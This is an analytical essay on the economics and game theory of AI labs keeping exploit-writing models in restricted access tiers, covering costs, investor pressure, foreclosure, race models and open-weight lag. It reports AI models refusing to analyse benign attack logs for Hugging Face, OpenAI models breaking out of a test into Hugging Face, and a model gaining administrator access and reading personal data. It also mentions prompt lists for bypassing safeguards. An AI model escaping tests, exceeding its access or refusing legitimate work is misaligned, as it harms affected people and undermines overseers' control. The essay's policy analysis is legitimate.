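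Blocked requests are a bigger commercial problem because they annoy customers who have no interest in hacking. Anthropic loosened its safeguards in September in response to complaints about how often Fable refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers also disliked the monitoring. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, points out that the 30-day retention rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no data. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The safeguards on the public tier may therefore have cost Anthropic more than the closed restricted tier did. A lab can keep the restricted tier closed and still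 recover much of that loss with more accurate classifiers and less intrusive monitoring.

### Investors' expectations

Forrester thought the release of Fable 5 was inevitable because a lab about to go public would not withhold its best model indefinitely. The argument is good for whole models but weaker for exploit-writing, which Anthropic was still withholding when it listed in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

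Investors care a lot about growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% from the first quarter to the second but only 47% from the second to the third. In October, some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed some of its finances, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). There is no evidence that the restricted tier caused that cut. But half a trillion dollars is far more than a lab could earn by selling access to exploit-writing, so a restriction that visibly slowed growth would cost the lab's owners much more than the lost sales.

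In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested testing whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors.

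There is weak evidence that an approaching stock market listing encourages labs to loosen restrictions. Axios noted that in September Anthropic, which was close to publishing its prospectus, was courting customers with fewer blocks, while OpenAI, which was at an earlier stage of going public, was limiting Astra. But this compares only two labs in one week, and OpenAI had a more obvious reason for caution because Astra had just reached the "Critical" level.

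Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing that the company would not bend to business or political pressure over how fast it trains and deploys models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to open a tier, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share and a trust elects four of the seven directors. But shareholders can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt the founders and employees who make the decision.

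Anthropic postponed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of model parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Because the safeguards also protected the company's most valuable asset, the delay is limited evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices.

### Defenders and countries without access

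Some arguments for opening a restricted tier are unrelated to a lab's profits. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, the intrusion left more than 17,000 log entries, too many for Hugging Face's security team to read quickly, so the team sent them to leading commercial models, including Fable 5. The models refused to read them because they were full of attack code, he writes, so the team downloaded GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to analyse the logs on its own machines.

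Yadav mainly argues that nobody can list the next victims in advance. Hugging Face did not fit the categories that Anthropic admitted to Glasswing. OpenAI later invited Hugging Face into its own programme, but that will not help whichever organisation is attacked next. Yadav adds that Glasswing barely covers the Global South, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever is publicly available.

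Smaller security firms similarly complain that they compete with companies that have better tools because a lab approved those companies for access. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, from Axios, reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and Forrester thought the gap between haves and have-nots in security had widened, partly because approved users must also be able to afford the model. Barlow (2026), in *Releasing a model this capable comes with risks*, reported that early users were calling even Fable 5 a "preview of AI inequality".

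The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for better classifiers but a weaker one for opening the restricted tier. Anthropic lists reading logs as a benign use, so the classifier probably made a mistake. A hospital under attack mainly needs help with logs and patches, which a public model could give without also writing exploits for the attackers. Independent penetration testers and small security firms have a better case for opening the tier, since writing exploits is part of their job. Vetting could serve them too, but it takes Anthropic days or weeks, and a company under attack may have only hours.

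*Behold Mythos!* objects instead to Fable 5's limits on helping to build advanced AI, comparing them to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival applications. Suspicion of commercial motives is more reasonable here than with the limits on hacking, because many of the people Anthropic blocks are potential competitors.

### What a closed tier protects

A damaging incident could cost a lab far more than it earned from the customer responsible. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model after release at great expense. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) described how four of Anthropic's models accidentally reached real computer systems during security tests, because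 an outside tester had left them connected to the internet. One model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data.

Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic also faces a lawsuit from advocacy groups, which allege that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A restricted tier is only a partial defence, since the allegation is about building the models at all. But if a lab opened functions it had publicly called too dangerous to sell, and someone misused them, its own statements would be much of the evidence against it.

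Government goodwill is valuable for the same reason. The June suspension happened because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) asked whether investors had accounted for the risk that the government could switch off the company's flagship product overnight. The order covered the public model even with its safeguards on, so restricting the hacking functions did not guarantee goodwill. Opening them would presumably make another order more likely.

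A closed tier also limits distillation, because competitors can't train on answers they can't get. When most revenue comes from models less than six months old, even a short delay before a copy appears is worth money. The protection covers only the withheld functions, so for everything else a lab has to catch distillers among its ordinary customers.

Anthropic probably withheld Mythos in April partly to save computing power. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to serve Mythos widely, according to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. Anthropic's plans in June support his view, since the company intended to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity.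 By November, Fable 5.2 was available on all paid plans. A shortage of chips explains why a lab would withhold a whole model, but not why it would withhold exploit-writing, which needs no more computing than other long programming tasks.

### Is the restriction marketing?

Restricting Mythos Preview was good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another DeepLearning.AI article, said the restriction had elements of a publicity stunt and argued that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while it was ahead of its competitors. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Glasswing was responsible, and that it was also excellent brand-building because it appealed to the chief security officers who influence what large companies buy.

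Publicity was probably more a welcome benefit of restricting Mythos Preview than the reason for it. AISI's tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking, so there was a real danger to guard against. Anthropic also kept the model restricted for more than a month after GPT-5.5 had roughly matched it, when Anthropic no longer had a clear lead to advertise and the restriction cost it more.

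A lab might also charge more for access that few can get, and Anthropic at first seemed to do so. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus, but Anthropic gave Glasswing members $100 million in credits, so the list price shows little about what they would have paid. The prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* confirm that the premium for restricted access disappeared in June.

| Release | Who could use it | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
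|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing members | $25 | $125 |
| Fable 5, June | Everyone | $10 | $50 |
| Mythos 5, June | Vetted users | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Everyone | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2, November | Everyone | $8 | $40 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted users | $8 | $40 |

The price fell by 68% in seven months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that September's update also made it 75% cheaper for the model to reuse text it had already processed. Long tasks therefore became cheaper even though the basic price did not change. Competition was pushing prices down across the industry. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July and that Anthropic had cut Opus by 20% in September. Mythos became cheaper along with Fable, although the public couldn't buy it. Anthropic may have chosen not to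 charge vetted defenders more because it wants them to use the model, or it may have been unable to because OpenAI and Google offer restricted models of their own.

### Besanson's model of exclusion

A lab that competes with its own customers can profit from restricting access to a model, even without charging a premium for it. Many companies build products on Anthropic's models, and some of these products, such as the coding tool Cursor, compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. If Anthropic kept a better model for itself and a few partners, other companies' products would look worse, and some of their users might switch to Anthropic's. Economists call this vertical foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models it mathematically, with a part about restricted tiers added in response to Mythos Preview.

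Two numbers describe the restriction. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the public one, as a fraction of the restricted model's capability:

τ = (restricted − public) / restricted

If the restricted model scores 100 on some test and the public model scores 70, τ is 0.30. The second number, κ, is the share of paying customers the lab excludes. It is 0 when everyone has access and close to 1 when only a few partners have it.

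In the model, building on the restricted tier multiplies a product's underlying quality by 1 + τ, while excluded companies' products get no boost. Users choose between products by quality and price. As τ rises, the excluded products fall further behind, and as κ rises, more companies are excluded. Besanson concludes that the lab's gain from exclusion increases with both τ and κ, as long as the other is above zero. The lab gains nothing if τ is zero, because the restricted tier then adds no quality, or if κ is zero, because no company is excluded.

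For Mythos Preview, Besanson estimates τ at 0.25 to 0.40 from cybersecurity tests that compare it with Opus 4.7, and sets κ at 0.95. Their product is therefore between about 0.24 and 0.38. Besanson compares this rough index with a proposed threshold of 0.2 for closer regulatory attention, but stresses that his figures for individual companies are illustrative.

The value of κ is particularly imprecise. Besanson bases it on about 12 Glasswing partners, but also counts more than 300,000 business customers, which would put κ above 0.9999. Using that figure raises the index only slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.40. If every customer counts equally, expanding Glasswing to 200 organisations hardly changed κ.

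Releasing Fable 5 changed τ much more. The gap between the two tiers fell to almost nothing for ordinary coding and office work, but it can still be very large for hacking. In OpenAI's August test, the restricted model had a completion rate of 95.0% and the public one 1.5%, which gives a τ of about 0.98. Because τ varies so much by task, a single value describes a tiered model poorly.

Besanson's proof also leaves out an important cost, the fees that excluded customers would have paid for the better model, while counting the users whom the lab wins from weakened competitors. (His analysis of a related tactic, giving competitors slower or less reliable service, does include lost fees.) Taken literally, the result implies that a lab always gains by excluding more customers, but then it is hard to explain why Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. The result describes one benefit of exclusion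 more convincingly than it describes a lab's total profit.

Besanson further argues that ordinary competition does not erode this benefit, which lasts as long as the lab chooses to withhold the model. This conclusion follows from his assumption that a single company supplies AI, so no competitor can offer an equivalent. He acknowledges this limitation and leaves the case of several suppliers to future work.

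Once there is a second supplier, the gap that matters is between the restricted model and the best one that excluded customers can get anywhere. Suppose again that the restricted model scores 100 and the lab's public one 70. If a competitor starts selling a model that scores 95 to everyone, the effective gap falls from 0.30 to 0.05. With κ at 0.95, the index drops from about 0.29 to 0.05, although the first lab has changed nothing. GPT-5.5 probably eroded much of Mythos Preview's advantage this way, but it did not erode the advantage in exploit-writing, because OpenAI also kept that capability from the public. The benefit of exclusion therefore lasts only while competitors restrict the same functions, and Besanson's model can't show whether they will.

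Foreclosure also looks unlikely to be Anthropic's main aim, because the company gave Google and Microsoft, which are among its strongest competitors, access to Mythos Preview from the start. Besanson himself accepts that restriction can benefit society when it prevents enough harm. He sees Anthropic's published reasons, choice of partners and promise of eventual release as points in its favour.

### How much revenue is at stake?

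There seems to be no public figure for the sales that labs lose by withholding hacking and biology functions. The best available clue is Anthropic's statement in June that safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. If that share fell by the same proportions as the cuts in blocking that Anthropic reported in September and November, it would now be below 1% (5% × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.9%).

This figure could overstate lost sales, because many customers whose sessions are blocked still pay Anthropic for their other work. It could also understate them, since it leaves out people who never bring Fable the work because they know it will refuse. Forrester predicted that the first document that security teams shared about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for bypassing its safeguards, which suggests considerable demand among specialists for the withheld functions.

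Suppose opening the restricted tier would add between 1% and 5% to Anthropic's sales. At the third-quarter rate, that is about $170 million to $850 million a quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, so the upper figure would be tempting, although the company would have to spend part of it on computing.

Opening a tier could also lead to a suspension like June's, and twenty days without sales costs a model about 5.5% of a year's revenue. If opening added 1% to the model's yearly sales, raising the chance of such a suspension that year by about 18 percentage points would cancel the gain. If it added 5%, the chance would have to rise by about 90 points. These estimates leave out lawsuits, the cost of repairing a model after an incident, and customers who leave for good, so the true thresholds are lower. They also assume that the lab has a large general business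 to protect. A lab with few customers would lose less in a suspension, and it could gain proportionally more by becoming the only one to sell exploit-writing to everybody.

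## When does one lab's release lead the others to follow?

The first lab to sell everyone access to a model that can write exploits has no competition until another lab does the same. Its earnings from opening access therefore depend on how competitors respond, which game theory can help analyze.

### Two labs, two choices

In this example, two labs have equally capable models, and each can keep its hacking functions in a restricted tier or open them. The table compares each lab's quarterly profit with what it would earn if both kept restricting. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

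| | Lab B restricts | Lab B opens |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restricts | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +3 |
| Lab A opens | A: +3, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If lab B restricts access to its model, lab A gains nothing by restricting too and gains 3 by opening, because B's frustrated customers switch to A. If B opens, A loses 1 by opening too and 2 by staying restricted. A does better by opening in both cases, and so does B, so both open and each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both labs would have done better if both had restricted. The loss of 1 might come from price cuts, incidents and tighter regulation, which neither lab can offset by taking customers from the other.

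Now suppose a lab that opens alone can expect to lose 4 a quarter to lawsuits and government intervention, because everyone would know whose model an attacker had used, but that this loss disappears once both labs have opened and blame is harder to assign. Under these assumptions, opening alone brings −1 instead of +3, and each lab does best by making the same choice as the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, both labs restricting or both opening, in which neither lab gains by changing its choice alone.

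If the loss of 4 applied even after both labs had opened access, a lab would get −5 from opening and −2 from restricting. Each lab would then restrict access regardless of what the other did, so neither would need to trust the other.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

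Whether a lab follows a rival's release depends on how much it fears the consequences. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, makes this argument about the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If winning is worth W, a disaster would do harm D, and q is the chance that the winner's AI causes one, then racing against a side that has stopped has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D), which is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

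A lab that is alone in opening access could make the same calculation, but it would leave out much of the harm. The disaster in the essay destroys both sides, whereas a hacking incident mainly hurts the people attacked. The lab counts only the harm that reaches it through courts, regulators and lost customers, so the danger to the public has to be greater before restricting access becomes the lab's best choice.

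Labs could also earn more when they all open access than when they all restrict it. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and it gives the labs no reason to cooperate on restricting access, even if the public suffers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that starts as a deadlock. In each round, two careful companies earn 1 each and two careless ones earn 2 each, but a careless company may lose everything at the end. Over the whole race, two careful companies average 59 each. Two that are always careless average 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is their chance of losing everything, so both earn more on average by being careless unless p exceeds about 13%. Similarly, if penetration testers would spend more on access than incidents would cost the labs, the labs as a group would gain by opening.

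The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drove players to take risks. This suggests that weaker labs, which have fewer customers to lose, are likely to be the first to open access.

A competitor doesn't always follow. If A lost only 0.5 by staying restricted while B was open, it would stay restricted rather than lose 1 by opening. That may be why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted after GPT-5.5 went on general sale.

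### How much trust does restriction need?

In an assurance game, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company in this position should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected value, given the probability p that its competitor will cooperate.

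In the assurance version of the table, a lab that restricts gets 0 if its competitor also restricts and −2 if its competitor opens. Its expected payoff is therefore −2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the competitor restricts. A lab that opens gets −1 either way, so restricting is better if the lab thinks its competitor is more than 50% likely to restrict.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation:

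- Companies trust one another to cooperate.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that takes advantage of others' cooperation gains little.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

A lab has the most control over what it loses if it cooperates and its competitor doesn't. It can keep more customers by vetting them faster and blocking fewer harmless requests. If that cut the loss from 2 to 1.25, the lab would need to be only 20% confident that its competitor will cooperate, instead of 50%. Better classifiers can therefore help keep a tier closed, even though they may look like looser restrictions from outside.

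Askell and colleagues admit that they treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, when in practice it comes in degrees and companies may not be able to tell whether others are keeping to an agreement. OpenAI, for example, can't easily tell why Anthropic is blocking fewer requests, so trust could decline even if no lab has done anything wrong.

### The threat of matching

Labs face this choice repeatedly, so even in a prisoner's dilemma a lab may keep access restricted because it expects competitors to match a release. Compared with when all labs restrict access, a lab that opens alone gains d each quarter until its competitors follow, and each lab loses c each quarter once all have opened. In the first table, d is 3 and c is 1.

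The lab gives future quarters less weight for two reasons. First, it prefers money sooner, so 1 earned next quarter is worth δ today, where δ is the discount factor. Second, each quarter there is a chance h that an outside supplier ends the restriction by offering the same capability to everyone. After that, it makes no difference which lab opened first, so the threat of matching has no effect. Each quarter therefore has β = δ(1 − h) times the weight of the one before.

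Suppose competitors take one quarter to match an opening and then never restrict again. The opener gains d in the first quarter and loses c in every later one:

d − c(β + β² + β³ + …) = d − cβ/(1 − β)

Continuing to restrict brings 0. The lab therefore has no reason to open if d is at most cβ/(1 − β), which rearranges to:

β ≥ d/(d + c)

If matching takes T quarters, the opener collects d for all of them, and the condition becomes:

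β^T ≥ d/(d + c)

With d = 3 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.75. A δ of 0.97, equivalent to an interest rate of about 13% a year, gives these results:

| Chance of an outside supplier each quarter (h) | Quarters needed to match (T) | β^T | Does restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.776 | Yes |
| 50% | 1 | 0.485 | No |
| 20% | 2 | 0.602 | No |

If labs take one quarter to match a rival's release, restriction fails once h, the chance per quarter that an outside supplier arrives, exceeds about 23%. At that rate, the average wait for the outside supplier is 13 months. How quickly open-weight models catch up can therefore determine whether frontier labs have any reason to restrain one another.

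If c is zero or negative, the right-hand side is 1 or more, while β is always below 1. No threat of matching can then deter a lab from opening, because the lab loses nothing if everyone opens.

A lab can match a release quickly if it already has an equally capable model in a restricted tier, because it doesn't need to train another. Restriction would hold if competitors matched within about 36 days at an h of 50%, or within about 15 weeks at an h of 20%. OpenAI took 37 days to drop DALL-E 2's waitlist after Stable Diffusion came out. When labs can follow quickly, restriction unravels faster once one lab releases, but releasing first is also less profitable.

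The calculation is too optimistic about restriction if customers stay with the opener after other labs match it. Suppose these customers bring the opener an extra 0.5 a quarter from then on. Its later losses fall from 1 to 0.5 a quarter, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.86, so restriction fails even with an h of 20%. This is a realistic concern for labs whose customers tend to spend more each year.

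Competitors must also have good reason to carry out the threat. They do in the first table, where they lose 1 by matching and 2 by staying restricted, but they wouldn't if staying restricted lost them less than matching. A threat never to restrict again also makes no allowance for mistakes. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop an error or misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust.

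Restriction is even harder to sustain if the labs know when it will end. Suppose two labs know that an open-weight equivalent will appear in exactly four quarters. Nothing deters them from opening access in the fourth quarter, since no time remains for retaliation. But if both will open access then anyway, nothing deters them from doing so in the third quarter, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, including the present one. A vague forecast, such as Anthropic's estimate that competitors will reach Mythos's level in 6 to 12 months, is less damaging than a firm date would be.

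### Thresholds and cascades

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how such choices work in larger groups. He began with professional ice hockey players, who would not wear helmets even after one of them suffered a serious brain injury. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. Yet in secret ballots players almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets, according to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times. A lab that reluctantly opens access to its model could likewise support a rule against doing so, provided the rule also bound its competitors.

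In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. A lab's threshold is the number of competitors offering open access at which keeping its own model restricted hurts the lab more than opening it would.

Suppose five labs have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where a lab's threshold is the number of other labs that must open before it will. The lab with a threshold of 0 opens unprompted, the lab with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all five have opened. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the first lab still opens but no other lab is willing to be second, even though the average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2. As Macy and Evtushenko point out in a later re-examination of the model, Granovetter shifted attention from people's average level of interest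 to how it is distributed among them. A survey showing that most labs want to restrict would therefore be little help in predicting whether restriction will last.

An outside supplier can restart the process. If an open-weight developer releases an equivalent model, the labs with thresholds of 2 see two open suppliers and release theirs too. That makes four open suppliers, so the remaining labs follow.

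Anthropic's rule on vulnerability searches with Fable 5 depended on what other widely available models could find, so it was in effect a published threshold of 1. The company set no such condition for exploit development. A cascade could therefore lead labs across the industry to allow vulnerability searches while still restricting exploit development.

In Granovetter's model, everyone who acts has equal influence on the others. But if OpenAI opened access to its model, it would probably take more customers from Anthropic than a small developer would by doing the same. Labs can also open access gradually. A lab that would never be second to open access completely might still be second to vet users less strictly, and several rounds of small steps could greatly loosen restrictions across the industry.

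### When one lab misjudges the danger

A lab may also open because it believes that doing so is safe. If each of five labs independently has a 10% chance of believing this, the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten labs, it is 65%. If every other lab will open once one lab has (a threshold of 1), these are also the chances that the whole industry opens.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when each member of a group acts on personal judgement, somebody will act more often than is good for the group, even if everyone wants what is best for society. It takes only one person who underestimates the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth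 less. A lab that overestimates the danger can't offset another lab's underestimate, because restricting access to its own model doesn't restrict access to anyone else's.

The 41% figure is probably too high for labs that see much of the same evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several labs, and the labs talk to the same security agencies. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be 10%. Sharing test results should therefore reduce the curse, but a mistake in a shared test could mislead all of them at once.

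Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique, notes that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. Recent experience with AI also gives the critique some support. Hugging Face, for instance, relied on an open-weight model to analyse a break-in at the company. A rule that let cautious labs veto every release would have prevented some good as well as some harm.

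### Models of races to build AI

Most formal work on competition between labs concerns races to build a powerful model, where the main worry is that developers will skimp on safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

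Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = μ/(en)

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

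In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know their own skill or each other's. For example, a leading team that knows its competitor is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

The effects of enmity and the number of competitors probably carry over to restricted tiers, since each additional lab is another that might open its tier. Other assumptions of the race model don't carry over. In the model, one team wins permanently, whereas a lab that opens a tier wins some customers until others match it. Teams in the model also gain speed by neglecting safety, but labs have already built the models in their restricted tiers, so opening a tier doesn't help them build those models faster.

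Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The model applies to a lab deciding how much to spend on classifiers before a launch. It applies less to a lab opening an existing tier, which requires little more than a decision and enough chips.

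*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, danger that falls partly on others, and competition for a prize. All three have counterparts when a lab decides whether to keep a model in a restricted tier: the lab discounts future losses, bears only part of the harm to victims of hacking, and can take customers from competitors.

### Watching what competitors do

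*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), presents the model closest to the repeated game above. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or match the pace of safety research.

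Whether competing firms race or restrain their speed, called pacing, depends on the risk of disaster. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its competitor's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. In the middle range, a firm can't get its competitor to slow down just by slowing down itself, because a competitor committed to racing would overtake it.

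Fudenberg and Koh also show that, when racing is a credible threat and firms see each other's moves at once, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms do at least as well under it as under mutual racing. The condition for restricted tiers gives a similar result as the matching time T approaches zero. Since β^T then approaches 1, restriction holds whenever c is positive, however large d is, because a lab that opens first has almost no time alone in the market.

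If firms can hide their progress until they release a model, one can build a lead before the other reacts and keep it afterwards. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing fails once the delay before a rival sees that progress is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track what labs are developing internally.

A lab can hardly open access to a model in secret, because customers have to know what they can buy. But competitors may take months to notice that a lab has loosened its restrictions by approving weaker applications or moving a classifier's boundary, so the threat that they will do the same is less of a deterrent. Someone could shorten this delay by regularly sending the same requests to every lab's public models and publishing the results.

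More information generally helps labs decide whether to keep a tier closed, because they need to know whether competitors are still restricting access. Armstrong and colleagues' warning is about a different kind of information. In their model, teams learn how strong their competitors are, so a leader can tell when it must take risks.

Faster detection can still backfire when trust between labs is limited. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that have this preference but suspect a competitor might never stop. They race until disaster when trust is low, and may either stop immediately or race to the end when it is moderate. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race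 forever. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can eliminate the outcome in which both stop immediately, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

Labs with restricted tiers have an easier task in this respect, because none of them has to go first. But they differ from one another more than the firms in these models do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own model of a race between two identical players. A large lab may have good reason to restrict access while a small one does not, because the small lab has less to lose from a suspension and more to gain from new customers.

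### How long should a head start last?

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model restricted access as a lab's choice of how many weeks to give defenders a new AI model before attackers can use it too. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Because defenders have more steps, giving both sides the same better model leads to more attacks and almost no benefit to defenders.

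A head start helps because it gives defenders a stronger model than attackers have. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two vulnerabilities, is 24 weeks. It cuts the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. Anthropic waited nine weeks before releasing Fable 5, but kept exploit-writing restricted after that.

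The 24-week figure is only a rough guide. Landolt and colleagues had a panel of AI personas estimate how good each model was at each step, and they had no data on what delay costs a lab. With one vulnerability instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. The case for some head start is firmer, because having one was the best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations for each new model.

The paper leaves competition between labs to future work, but its model suggests that labs would give defenders a shorter head start, because losing customers to a competitor raises the cost of delay. Attackers also need only one supplier, so if one lab waits 24 weeks and another opens an equally capable model after nine, defenders get only nine weeks. The first lab bears the cost of waiting another fifteen weeks for almost no benefit.

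## How soon do open-weight models match a restricted one?

A developer with no restricted tier can also end a head start. Most of the companies behind the leading open-weight models are Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a company publishes a model's parameters, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

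Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, considers open models that anyone can run privately a bigger danger than Mythos, because criminal groups could use them at many stages of their work. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, adds that most AI policy assumes a few companies that control access to their models, an assumption that fails once anyone can download a powerful one. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells only closed models.)

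A restriction's effect depends on its lead time, the time between when a capability first appears in a restricted tier and when it appears somewhere without comparable limits.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, AISI published a study of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, it looked for the closed models that performed about as well and measured how much earlier they came out.

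AISI began with 70 short tasks in areas such as exploit development, cryptography and reverse-engineering software. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with more than ten years' experience. It gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking skills.

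AISI then tested the models on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it had used to compare GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. AISI's overall estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag therefore understates how far V4-Pro is behind on long attacks. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

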